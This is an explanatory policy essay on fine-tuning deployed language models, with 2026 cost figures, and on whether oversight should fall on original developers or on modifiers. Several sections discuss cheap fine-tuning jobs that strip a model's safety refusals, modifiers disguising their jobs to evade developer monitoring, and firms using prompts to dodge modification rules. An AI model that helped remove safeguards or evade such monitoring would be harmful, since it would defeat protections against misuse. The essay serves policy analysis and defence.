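# Where Safety Oversight Should Apply When Deployed Models Are Cheap to Fine-Tune

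## How deployed models are fine-tuned and what it costs

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further, on a much smaller dataset than the one used to build it. A hospital-software firm might fine-tune a general language model on clinical notes so that it drafts discharge letters in the right format. A hobbyist might fine-tune one to write better dialogue for a game. The practice is common because building a new general-purpose model is so expensive. Hacker and Holweg point out in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that doing so makes no economic sense for most organisations, which adapt someone else's model instead.

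Most safety work happens before a model is fine-tuned. The companies that build large models test them for dangerous abilities and train them to refuse harmful requests, and regulators have so far concentrated on those companies too. But fine-tuning, often done by people the original company has never heard of, can change how a model behaves, including whether it still refuses. People who work on AI policy therefore disagree about whether oversight should apply to the company that first trained the model, whoever modifies it, or the product it ends up in. Much of that disagreement depends on facts about who does what to a model, what they can see while they do it, and how much it costs them.

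### From pre-training to deployment

A language model with 70 billion parameters contains 70 billion numbers, also called weights, that determine how it processes text. Training sets these numbers. The first and by far the most expensive stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The organisation that does this is the original developer. It chooses the data, holds the weights and pays for the computing, so it can see everything that happens at this stage.

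A freshly pre-trained model continues whatever text it receives, including harmful text. The same developer therefore gives it safety training, a shorter stage that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. The developer then tests the model, sometimes with outside evaluators. The tests cover one fixed set of weights and any filters the developer plans to run around it.

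A developer can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send text and get text back through an interface called an API. Or it can publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and change the model, which is then called open-weight. The developer of an open-weight model cannot know who is running a copy or what they have done to it, and cannot take the copy back.

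*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines modifiers broadly as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model that another actor developed. This includes individuals, academics, start-ups and multinationals, as well as people who want the model to do harm. Nobody seems to have a good count of modifiers, but the paper estimates that there are thousands. It cites the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. It also cites Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which permits modification and grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Neither figure counts modifiers, since one person can upload many models and an Azure customer can use a model without modifying it. Still, "thousands" looks like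 a safe lower bound, and both figures are now old.

The modifier knows its own data and purpose but usually knows little about what went into pre-training or how the safety training worked. Williams and colleagues argue that it may therefore weaken a safeguard without noticing. The original developer knows the model well but cannot foresee every change that thousands of strangers might make.

The deployer comes last in the chain and puts the model into a product or service. The hospital-software firm would be both modifier and deployer, but a different firm could download the finished model from a sharing site and build on it, knowing nothing about the data it was trained on. The deployer can see real users and what they ask for, which people earlier in the chain often can't.

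Hacker and Holweg set out a scale of ways to adapt a model. It begins with careful prompting and changes to settings such as "temperature" (how random the output is), followed by giving the model an organisation's own documents to consult. Fine-tuning is near the top, below only distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The lower steps leave the weights unchanged, so tests of the released model still examine the weights in use, though prompts and documents can change the output. After fine-tuning, the weights in use differ from those that were tested. Hacker and Holweg would therefore split the testing, with the original developer testing the base model under general conditions and the customiser testing the adapted model in its intended setting.

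### Fine-tuning through a service and fine-tuning downloaded weights

How much anyone other than the modifier can see depends mostly on where the fine-tuning takes place.

In the simplest kind of fine-tuning service, the company that owns the model also does the training. The customer uploads a file of examples, the company trains the model on them, and the customer can use the tuned model but never gets the weights. The company can inspect the data before training, test the tuned model before making it available, filter its inputs and outputs, and withdraw it if something goes wrong, though it may not do all of this well.

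OpenAI has run the best-known service of this kind and is now closing it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and no customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job from 6 January 2027. Models already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. The reason was apparently commercial. Spheron's *LLM Fine-Tuning Cost 2026* (2026), a blog post from a company that rents out computing hardware, quotes OpenAI as saying that newer models follow instructions well enough for prompting to do the job faster and more cheaply. According to the same post, Anthropic offers no fine-tuning through its own API and supports it only for an old model, Claude 3 Haiku, on Amazon's cloud. So the arrangement that gives one company the fullest view of a modification is becoming less available for OpenAI's and Anthropic's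 models.

None of those opportunities exist when the modifier downloads the weights. It runs the training on its own or rented machines, and nobody else has to see the data, the resulting weights or how the model is used. Unlike a customer of a fine-tuning service, the modifier can examine the weights directly. Williams and colleagues suggest that this may leave it better placed to find and fix problems it has caused, but the access helps only if the modifier wants to look for them.

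A large part of the current market falls between the two. Companies such as Together AI fine-tune open-weight models on their own hardware and give the customer the result. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for researchers, explains how to upload a dataset, start the job from a web page or command line, and copy the small file it produces to a local cluster to run the model there. Huynh's *Tinker Model Pricing* (2026) describes the same option at Tinker, the fine-tuning service of the AI company Thinking Machines. While the job runs, the service holds the training data and could in principle screen it. Once the customer has the file, the service has no more control over the model than the publisher of any open-weight model has. The original developer need not be involved.

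Fine-tuning through these services also takes much less skill than it used to. At Tinker's launch, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the company's claim that the service automatically selects the hardware for each job and recovers when a run fails.

### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Mechanically, fine-tuning is more of the same training. The program shows the model a piece of text, the model assigns probabilities to each next token, and a formula turns the gap between those probabilities and the actual text into a single number, the loss. The program then works out, for every weight, how much a small increase would raise or lower the loss. That set of slopes is the gradient. It points towards higher loss, so each weight takes a small step the opposite way:

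W ← W − η∇L

Here W is the weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the step size. Pre-training starts from random numbers and repeats this update an enormous number of times, while fine-tuning starts from the released weights and repeats it far fewer times on far fewer examples.

Safety training and later fine-tuning change the same weights by much the same method. The model doesn't store its refusals in a separate place that later training can't change, so fine-tuning can weaken them. How much fine-tuning it takes to make a safeguard fail is an experimental question.

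Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to hold each weight, its gradient and, with the usual training method, two running averages of past gradients. Spheron puts the total for a 70-billion-parameter model at about 860 gigabytes. That requires eleven 80-gigabyte H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chip used in most price comparisons. A company can get that many chips, but it is inconvenient.

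Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of the nuisance. A model's weights come in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and trains a small add-on beside it, so that the model in effect uses

W' = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. Multiplied together, they give a matrix of the same size as W, which is why the addition works. The width of B, which is also the height of A, is the rank. (Most software also multiplies BA by a fixed scaling number.) B normally starts out as all zeros, so at the first step W' equals W and the model behaves exactly as it did on release. Training then changes only A and B.

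A matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 holds 67,108,864 numbers. At rank 16, B has 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 numbers and A has the same, so LoRA trains 262,144 numbers, or about 0.4 per cent of the full matrix's total. The computer needs gradients and running averages only for those. Spheron estimates that LoRA reduces the memory needed to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model to about 159 gigabytes, or two H100s. Quantised LoRA (QLoRA), which also stores the frozen weights at lower precision, fits on one H100.

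The add-on, or adapter, is also small enough to share easily. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it takes up hundreds of megabytes, compared with about 140 gigabytes for the full weights. Anyone who has the base model can load the adapter on top of it. The modifier can also permanently add the adapter to the base model's weights, which produces a model of the same size and form as the original.

The small size of a LoRA adapter does not seem to limit most fine-tuning. Huynh cites 2025 research from Thinking Machines, which argued that LoRA matches full fine-tuning as long as the adapters cover all of the model's layers and the dataset does not hold more information than they can absorb. He adds that a team at Hugging Face reproduced the result. LoRA is the only kind of training that Thinking Machines sells, so the independent replication adds some credibility. The exception is training on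 very large bodies of new text, which is closer to continued pre-training than to the fine-tuning most modifiers do.

### How much computing it takes

A widely used estimate gives the computing that a training run needs as

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

counted in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer. The 6 has a simple origin. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the way forward through the model, which makes two operations. The way back, which produces the gradient, takes about twice as many.

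Suppose the original developer pre-trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta reported for its Llama 3 models in 2024. The formula gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If a modifier then fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, or about 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each, that takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^7, or about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the number of tokens, and pre-training takes 1.5 million times as much compute as fine-tuning.

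LoRA lowers this a little further, but not in proportion to the 0.4 per cent figure above, because the text still has to pass through the whole model and the error signal still has to travel back through it. LoRA skips only the last third of the work, which is calculating a gradient for each frozen weight. This agrees with the Hugging Face team's finding, as Huynh relays it, that LoRA matched full fine-tuning with about two-thirds of the compute. LoRA's main saving is in memory, so a modifier needs fewer chips.

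Some fine-tuning is much heavier than in this example. Williams and colleagues cite a survey of techniques for improving finished models, in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. One per cent of 15 trillion tokens would be 150 billion tokens, 15,000 times as many as in the example. A rule that counts FLOP will treat these two jobs very differently, although both are called fine-tuning.

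### What it costs in 2026

Most fine-tuning services charge by the token. Together AI charges for every token processed in training and validation, so training on the same dataset three times costs three times as much. Most of its jobs have a $4 minimum. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists rates for about thirty model configurations, and OpenAI's *Pricing* still lists rates for customers who have access. The costs for 10 million training tokens are as follows.

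| Model | Service | Per million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 8 billion parameters | Thinking Machines, LoRA | $0.44 | about $4 |
| A standard 70-billion-parameter model | Together AI, LoRA (July 2026 rate, from Spheron) | $2.90 | $29 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 27 billion parameters | Thinking Machines, LoRA | $4.10 | $41 |
| The same 70-billion-parameter model | Together AI, every weight (July 2026 rate, from Spheron) | $7.25 | about $73 |
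| GPT-4.1, size not public | OpenAI, existing customers only | $25 | $250 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.8 trillion parameters | Thinking Machines, LoRA | $32 | $320 |

Price follows size only loosely, as the 27-billion-parameter model shows. Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the last row, is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that is far too large for a hobbyist to run at home. But it activates only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, and Thinking Machines charges for models of this type by the number of active parameters. Customers do not need to own or understand the hardware.

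Ten million tokens is a modest job. Commercial jobs often use 50 million or more, and their cost rises in proportion. Failed runs also add to the cost. Huynh mentions a published tutorial whose author fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,244 examples four times and spent about $25, including failed runs. New Tinker customers get $150 of free credit, which would have covered the full amount.

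Renting the hardware directly can be cheaper still. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of transactions in mid-October put the price of an H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Some companies charge far more, such as Fireworks, which also sells fine-tuning by the token and charges $8.00 an hour. An H100 can theoretically perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. On that assumption, the 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP of the worked example take about three chip-hours and cost between $8 and $24 at these rates. Pre-training the same model would take about 4.4 million chip-hours and cost about $12 million at the lowest rate.

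Real jobs are less tidy than that. Spheron gives worked examples for 70-billion-parameter models at its own rates from July 2026:

- about $20 for quantised LoRA on 25,000 examples, using one H100 for ten hours
- $81 to $142 for ordinary LoRA on two H100s
- about $1,785 for training every weight on 100,000 examples, three times over, on eleven H100s

The company rents out GPUs (chips like the H100), so its claim that a fine-tuning service costs about seven times as much as renting for the first of these jobs deserves some suspicion. It also calculates the service's price for 51.2 million tokens, a figure it derived for a different job with twice as many examples. If the two jobs had examples of the same length and used the same number of passes, the ratio would be about half as large. The company's absolute figures are more useful than the ratio, and they agree with the table to within a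 small multiple.

Prices can also rise. Tinker raised its training rates by about 10 per cent in July 2026, and Huynh says it attributed the increase to the rising cost of computing. H100 rental prices rose again in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). But a price of $30 could double or triple without deterring anyone who seriously wanted to modify a model.

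The computing bill also excludes labour. Somebody has to collect and clean the examples, which Spheron says routinely takes longer than the training, and on rented hardware somebody also has to write and supervise the training script. A few hours of an engineer's time cost more than most of the jobs in the table. The labour required is shrinking, if Spheron's advertising is right. Spheron offers an arrangement in which a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, does the scripting and supervision once the customer has approved the hourly price.

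These low prices benefit the hospital-software firm, which can have a model that suits its work for less than the cost of a day's consulting. Anyone else can pay the same prices, including people whose purposes the original developer tried to rule out, and in many cases only the modifier will know that the weights have changed. The developer spent millions of dollars training and months testing one set of weights, and a stranger can turn it into a different set over a weekend. Regulators therefore need to decide which step of training to oversee when the last one is this cheap and open to so many people.

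## The case for overseeing the original developer before release

One answer is to check a model before anyone outside the company that trained it can modify it. A regulator would then have few organisations to watch. Williams and colleagues put the number of modifiers in the thousands, but only a few companies can afford to pre-train the most capable models, and those companies generally have the resources to address the risks.

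The list of developers to oversee could be short. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The 70-billion-parameter model from the cost example took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so it would fall below the compute threshold. A modifier would have to run the 10-million-token fine-tuning job about 2.4 million times to reach that threshold. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for the US Congress from Rep. Trahan's office, sets the compute threshold ten times higher.

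The argument also depends on models getting most of their knowledge from pre-training. In the cost example, the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens in pre-training and 10 million in fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues describe fine-tuning as often a way to elicit specific capabilities, which suggests that the model already had much of what fine-tuning brings out. The programmer who blogs as antirez disagrees with Anthropic about where the main risk lies, but he accepts a similar premise, that a model without strong pre-training in a field stays limited there, however capable it is otherwise. If so, a tester who has the pre-trained weights can discover most of what a cheap fine-tuning job could later bring out, and a developer can leave dangerous subjects out of the original training data. The premise is weaker for a modifier who uses 1 per cent of the original compute, since 150 billion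 tokens can teach a model a lot that is new.

A developer also can't recall weights that other people have copied. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that companies signed in defense of open-weight models, concedes that developers can't control weights after publishing them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

For an open-weight model, the check before release is the last one that can change what everybody gets. Because the weights will change afterwards, testers have to fine-tune the model themselves, as a hostile modifier would, and measure what it can do then. Recording that the finished model refuses to help with a weapon isn't enough. OpenAI did a version of this fine-tuning test in 2025 before it published an open-weight model.

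Current proposals don't all go this far. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, uses aviation as its example. It calls for qualified third parties to test powerful models and for the government to see that their release is "blocked or reversed" if they fall short. For open weights, only blocking works, because a release can't be reversed once people have downloaded the weights. Anthropic's framework has a similar gap. One of its grounds for government action is a finding that a developer's models, "as deployed", pose a significant catastrophic risk even with active safeguards taken into account. That standard is reasonable for a model on the company's own servers, but someone who downloads the weights may have removed the safeguards, and the framework's list of developer duties does not mention testing for that.

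The same reasoning can also support oversight before a model is built. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), calls pre-deployment testing "necessary but not sufficient" because fine-tuning can undo safeguards after the test, and a dangerous model can leak, as Meta's LLaMA weights did, while its developer is still deciding what to do with it. CFG therefore wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build. antirez points out that a closed model is a few terabytes of data, and one person with access and bad intentions could turn it into an open one. This seems a good reason to guard the weights as well as test the model, and Anthropic's framework calls for both.

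American law falls well short of this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most ambitious state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice, including California's, had passed. ARI, a Washington advocacy group, complained that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. That complaint is slightly overstated, since Anthropic's framework lists a power to block unsafe models as an option.

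### What the developer would have to do

Williams and colleagues set out the duties that a law could place on original developers because of what modifiers might do.

The bluntest measure is a limit on permitted modifications. In one example, the developer would have to prevent fine-tuning that uses more than 10 per cent of the original training compute, or carry out extra checks before allowing it. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 10 per cent means 1.5 trillion tokens, 150,000 times as many as the $29 job used. The limit would apply to a company continuing pre-training on a large scale, but not to any cheap job, including one that removes the model's refusals.

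A safety margin, or "buffer", is more useful against cheap fine-tuning. Developers increasingly write a safety case for a model, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a particular use. With a buffer, the safety case must also hold for the model as modifiers are likely to change it. Suppose regulators consider a model too dangerous once it can complete half the tasks in a test of biological weapons skills, and the developer's own fine-tuning adds 15 percentage points to the score. To allow fine-tuning, the developer would need a model that scored well below 35 per cent, because modifiers may think of methods that its staff did not. It would also have to tell modifiers roughly how much change the margin allows for.

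After release, the developer would monitor fine-tuning through its API, looking, for example, for training data about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, or for signs that a job had weakened the model's safeguards. If the developer found a prohibited modification, it would have to report the modification to the regulator, withdraw the customer's access, or both.

Their list of duties also includes testing for risky modifications, vetting customers, writing prohibited modifications into licences and sharing information with modifiers. Similar rules already exist in other industries. As Williams and colleagues point out, EU law makes sellers of certain chemicals check that a buyer has a legitimate use for them, because the chemicals can also be used to make bombs. American producers of food additives must give directions that keep food manufacturers within safe limits.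 Several AI companies say they already monitor customers, restrict fine-tuning and leave margins in their assessments, so a law would partly turn existing practices into obligations.

However, many of these duties are impractical for open models, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge.

| Duty | Model on the developer's own servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test for risky modifications | Before release and after each fine-tuning job | Useful mainly before release |
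| Leave a safety margin | Yes, and the developer can widen it later | Yes, but it is fixed at release |
| Share information with modifiers | Yes | Yes |
| Set licence terms | The developer can cut off a customer who breaks them | The developer has to find the offender and sue |
| Vet customers | Yes | At the first download at most, since copies circulate |
| Limit fine-tuning | Yes | No reliable way to enforce it |
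| Monitor and withdraw access | Yes | No |

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most of the safety work that still has an effect is work done before release. This supports the case for a pre-release check, but it also means that much depends on getting the check right. The duties that would let a developer correct a mistake apply to arrangements like OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which is closing, but don't cover a customer who fine-tunes an open-weight model through Together AI or Tinker.

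Williams and colleagues still expect duties on original developers to be necessary. A developer might meet a legal obligation by training its model to refuse questions about chemical weapons, and a modifier could override that training a week later. A law that ignored this possibility would be easy to defeat, and only the original developer can prepare for it before release.

Williams and colleagues do not expect these duties to be sufficient, because they all work through the developer. If the developer fails to act, or can't, the regulator has no direct power over the modifier. A company could also set up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on data that the parent may not use, although a law could prevent this by holding whoever has economic control responsible. Some modifiers will also evade the monitoring by disguising what they are doing. Williams and colleagues would therefore track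 harms from modified models and be ready to place obligations on some modifiers as well.

### The open-weight dispute of July 2026

Until the summer of 2026, much of this debate was confined to specialists. In June, according to ARI, the Trump administration in effect limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models. It also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. Together, these steps amounted to licensing without a licensing law. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies it suspected of distilling American models.

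The industry letter followed on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. The August copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 250 organisations, but not Anthropic. Few, if any, parties to this dispute seem disinterested. Together AI and Fireworks, which both signed, sell fine-tuning of open-weight models, and Nvidia sells the chips that most people run them on.

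The signatories concede that released weights can't be recalled, but they argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They say attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open models, they say, let many more researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

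Amodei answered three days later in a post for Anthropic. He wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals or terrorists, and he worried more that authoritarian governments would build the most powerful AI, with or without open weights. He asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

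He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control, but disagreed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while the defence took years. As a counterexample, antirez pointed to cybersecurity, where the volunteers who maintain open-source software need capable models to find bugs in it. The examples don't really conflict, because a maintainer can fix a bug as soon as a model finds it, whereas vaccinating a population takes longer.

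The sharper conflict is over "demonstrated harms". It is sensible to wait for evidence of harm before restricting most products, because the maker can recall them once the evidence arrives. But by the signatories' own concession, open weights can't be recalled. They don't explain how a regulator should respond to a harm demonstrated by a model that is already on thousands of computers. They don't reject testing, though, and they praise rigorous evaluation. A company could sign the letter and support Amodei's third measure with little inconsistency.

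Critics accused Anthropic of seeking a ban on open-weight models without calling it one. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, wrote on 12 July, before Amodei's post, that the company was "effectively" asking for "the wholesale banning of pretty much all the Chinese open weight models". He was objecting to Anthropic's campaign against distillation, not its testing proposal. After the post, Masnick (2026), in the Techdirt article *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused the company of wanting to ban the conditions that make good open models possible. He too was writing mostly about distillation. He observed that testing catches dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, which is close to Amodei's argument for testing, but he worried that mandatory testing would turn into box-checking that only the largest companies could afford.

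David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI czar, had already warned of regulatory capture, in which rules end up protecting the big companies they were supposed to restrain, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). In August he complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American office that issues driving licences and is known for long queues (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, read the proposals as narrower than a ban and thought regulation should focus on capability and risk rather than openness alone.

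Lambert has a better argument about testing itself. He expects any government review to move far more slowly for open models, partly because closed models are easier to secure and partly because their developers have better lobbyists. The difference in security would matter even if the reviewers were fair. Of two models equally able to help with a biological weapon, the closed one can pass if its filters work and its developer bans abusive customers. The open one has to pass with its safeguards removed, because some people will run it that way. Above some level of ability, a fair test would block open models and pass closed ones until someone finds safeguards that survive fine-tuning or builds models that never learned the dangerous material.

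Amodei proposed mandatory testing, not a ban, but the critics had a point. This testing would limit what anyone may publish, and more models will reach that limit as they improve. Amodei argues that testing should determine whether open models pose a greater risk, rather than anyone deciding in advance. That is fair, as long as the reviewers publish their standards and meet deadlines.

Where developers are located is probably a bigger weakness in the pre-release view. The developers are few, but some of those that publish their best weights are in China, and an American test can't stop a Chinese company from releasing a model that anyone can download. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons made with AI. Lambert also thinks only a global agreement could put a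 ceiling on open models, and he thinks one is a long way off. Until there is one, pre-release testing in the United States mostly constrains American developers.

### Unforeseen modifications and forbidden ones

A check before release doesn't need to anticipate each modification. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even a cooperative developer can't predict what thousands of strangers will do to its model. But a tester can find out whether cheap fine-tuning could turn the model into a competent assistant for making a pathogen without knowing who would try this or why. The tester can attempt it with more money and skill than most modifiers have, see how far the model gets, and leave a safety margin. Williams and colleagues add that testing together with clear operating limits for modifiers could still reduce the risk, even if it misses some modifications. With a closed model, the developer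 can also cut off a customer whose covert fine-tuning it later discovers.

This reply works for dangers that people can name beforehand, such as the four in Anthropic's framework: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the others worse. It works much less well for failures that no tester at the original developer would have thought to look for, such as a hospital-software firm's fine-tuned model leaving drug doses out of discharge letters.

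The reply also gets weaker as a released model ages. Testers use the fine-tuning methods available at the time, but open weights stay in circulation as those methods improve. People also build better tools around models, and CFG cites findings from Google DeepMind and OpenAI that such tools can give a model dangerous capabilities, such as deception and hacking. A developer can retest an old open-weight model and publish a warning, but it can't widen the margin on copies it no longer controls.

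Strict duties might also lead developers to forbid fine-tuning altogether, since that is the cheapest way to comply. A developer answerable for other people's modifications carries much of the risk, while most of the benefit goes to the modifiers and their customers. Williams and colleagues warn that forbidding fine-tuning could stifle innovation and entrench the large developers, and that monitoring might require companies to store users' conversations for long periods.

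Their proposals offer a partial answer. A rule can require extra checks on large modifications instead of prohibiting them, and it can require safeguards only where feasible. With standard terms, modifiers would know what they may do without having to ask. Exempting less capable models, as Amodei suggests, would spare small developers the cost of testing, but it would not protect small modifiers that depend on a large developer's model. The hospital-software firm would pay nothing for compliance but could still lose its product if the model's developer stopped allowing fine-tuning. The firm would then probably switch to an open-weight model, perhaps a Chinese one, and nobody would monitor how it was modified or used.

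It is unclear how strong this pressure would be, and Williams and colleagues leave the economic effects to further research. OpenAI and Anthropic had cut back or avoided fine-tuning on their own services without any such duty, so even weak pressure may lead developers to restrict it. Protecting a developer that passes the tests from liability for what modifiers do later could relieve the pressure. Under Anthropic's framework, however, complying with a federal regime would not by itself give a developer immunity or a safe harbour under state law, so a developer that passed every test and then allowed fine-tuning could still be sued over the result.

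## The case for overseeing whoever modifies a model

A developer sued over a stranger's fine-tuning can object that the stranger made the change. The hospital-software firm chose to train its model on clinical notes. It knows what the notes contain and what the letters are for, and it can test the modified model before anyone else has it. If the model has started leaving out drug doses, the firm could find out by reading fifty letters. On this view, responsibility should fall on whoever makes the change.

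Lawyers and economists often assign a duty to the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. Hacker and Holweg use this principle to defend duties on original developers, since one company can fix a flaw at the source so that a thousand customers don't each have to. This reasoning holds when all the customers inherited the flaw, but if one customer's data introduced it, then under the same principle, the duty falls on that customer.

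If the rules left out modifiers, nobody would be responsible for some models, either. Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech and produces a much riskier bot. The original developer had no part in this and may not know about it. If only original developers have duties, nobody has to assess the bot's risks.

Some other industries already regulate modifications. Williams and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft. To get the supplemental certificate it needs, the company must show that both the wingtips and the whole modified aircraft are safe. In Europe, a drug company can make a small change to an approved medicine by notifying the regulator, but needs approval in advance for a major one. The comparison is imperfect because most AI models, unlike these aircraft and medicines, have no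 original approval to amend.

### Hacker and Holweg's test

Hacker and Holweg propose a way to decide when someone who modifies a model also becomes a "provider" under the EU's AI Act. The Act places most duties concerning general-purpose models on the provider, who is normally the original developer.

One option is to treat every fine-tuning job as a major change until thorough testing shows otherwise. This arguably fits the Act's logic but could overwhelm small firms. A simpler option is to ignore any modification that uses less than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission has since adopted this criterion, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). It is easy to apply, but a small fine-tuning job can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and a new prompt or set of documents uses no training compute.

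Their own test keeps the compute threshold and adds "consequence scanning." They take the idea from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to list the ways a process could go wrong and rank them by severity, likely frequency and ease of detection. The modifier identifies everyone its model might affect, and how. It becomes a provider if it exceeds the compute threshold or if the scan reveals a major risk, unless it can produce extensive evidence to the contrary.

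Hacker and Holweg apply the test to each step of their scale, from prompting to distillation.

| Change to the model | Usual result | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| New standing instructions, or a "custom GPT" that packages instructions and documents | Minor | Instructions to deceive people or produce hate speech |
| Access to an organisation's documents | Minor | Very sensitive sources, such as nuclear safety data |
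| Light fine-tuning | Minor | Biased or risky data, or signs of unexpected harmful behaviour |
| Training on human or AI ratings of the model's answers | Substantial | Evidence that the risks have not changed |
| Changing the weights to disable refusals | Substantial | Compelling measures to reduce the risk |
| Distillation into a smaller model | A new model | None |

A modifier would take on the Act's heaviest safety duties only if its change affected the large-scale dangers that the Act calls systemic risks.

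The scan is the weak part because Hacker and Holweg give examples of major risks but no measurable cut-off, and the modifier who carries it out has a financial reason to find nothing. One passage would even treat a modification as minor if it reduces the risks most relevant to the model's purpose and worsens only one other risk. Read literally, that could excuse a medical model that makes fewer mistakes but now helps with a pathogen, although the rest of their paper clearly would not allow this.

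Firms also have a reason to game the categories. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company might steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, so that it could deny having made a substantial modification even when the effect was the same. Hacker and Holweg's scan covers prompts, so it would catch this if done honestly. A standard measurement would depend less on honesty. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues propose measuring how far a model's abilities, or its answers to individual questions, have moved from the original's. They also consider using compute and data as stand-ins, which are easier to measure but bring back the problem that modifications using little of either can have large effects.

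### Disabled refusals and an added language

Suppose someone buys the $29 job from the cost example and uses it to teach the 70-billion-parameter model to stop refusing harmful requests. The job would have to be 500,000 times larger to reach the threshold of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the original training compute, so a rule that only counted compute would not cover it. Under the combined test, the modifier would still become a provider, because the scan would find a major increase in risk.

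Suppose a company trains the same model on text in a language it handles badly and changes nothing else. The company would need 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, which is probably more text than most languages have online. If it reached the threshold, it would count as a provider on compute alone, but it could try to rebut this by running the same safety tests on both versions and showing that the results match. A more realistic job might use 1 per cent as many tokens as pre-training did, well short of the threshold, and the scan would probably find nothing alarming. A careful scan would still include a check that the model refuses harmful requests in the new language, since the original developer may never have trained it to.

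Both results seem right. A regulator could easily find the company with the enormous language job, which would spend about $4 million on computing at the lowest rental rate given earlier. The person who spent $29 is much harder to find, yet the test depends on that person scanning their own work and reporting the result.

### Testing, registers and liability

Hacker and Holweg want the modifier to repeat the original model's tests on the modified one and examine the differences. This comparison is central to the rest of their proposal. In their example, a chatbot assesses whether people are eligible for car insurance. If it discriminates against some customers and the unmodified model does the same, the original developer is ultimately responsible. If the discrimination appears only after fine-tuning, the fault lies in the modifier's data. Where both contributed to the harm, the injured person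 may be able to claim the full amount from either.

This requires a copy of the original model, which may be hard to get once the developer has retired it. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a voluntary repository of unmodified models and a voluntary register where modifiers would record the main features of their versions. To encourage deposits, a new law could presume that the original model was at fault if its developer had not deposited a copy. The developer could rebut this by showing its evidence to a neutral third party in confidence. Modifiers would gain little from registering except a reputation for responsibility, so those who registered would probably be the ones who raised little concern anyway.

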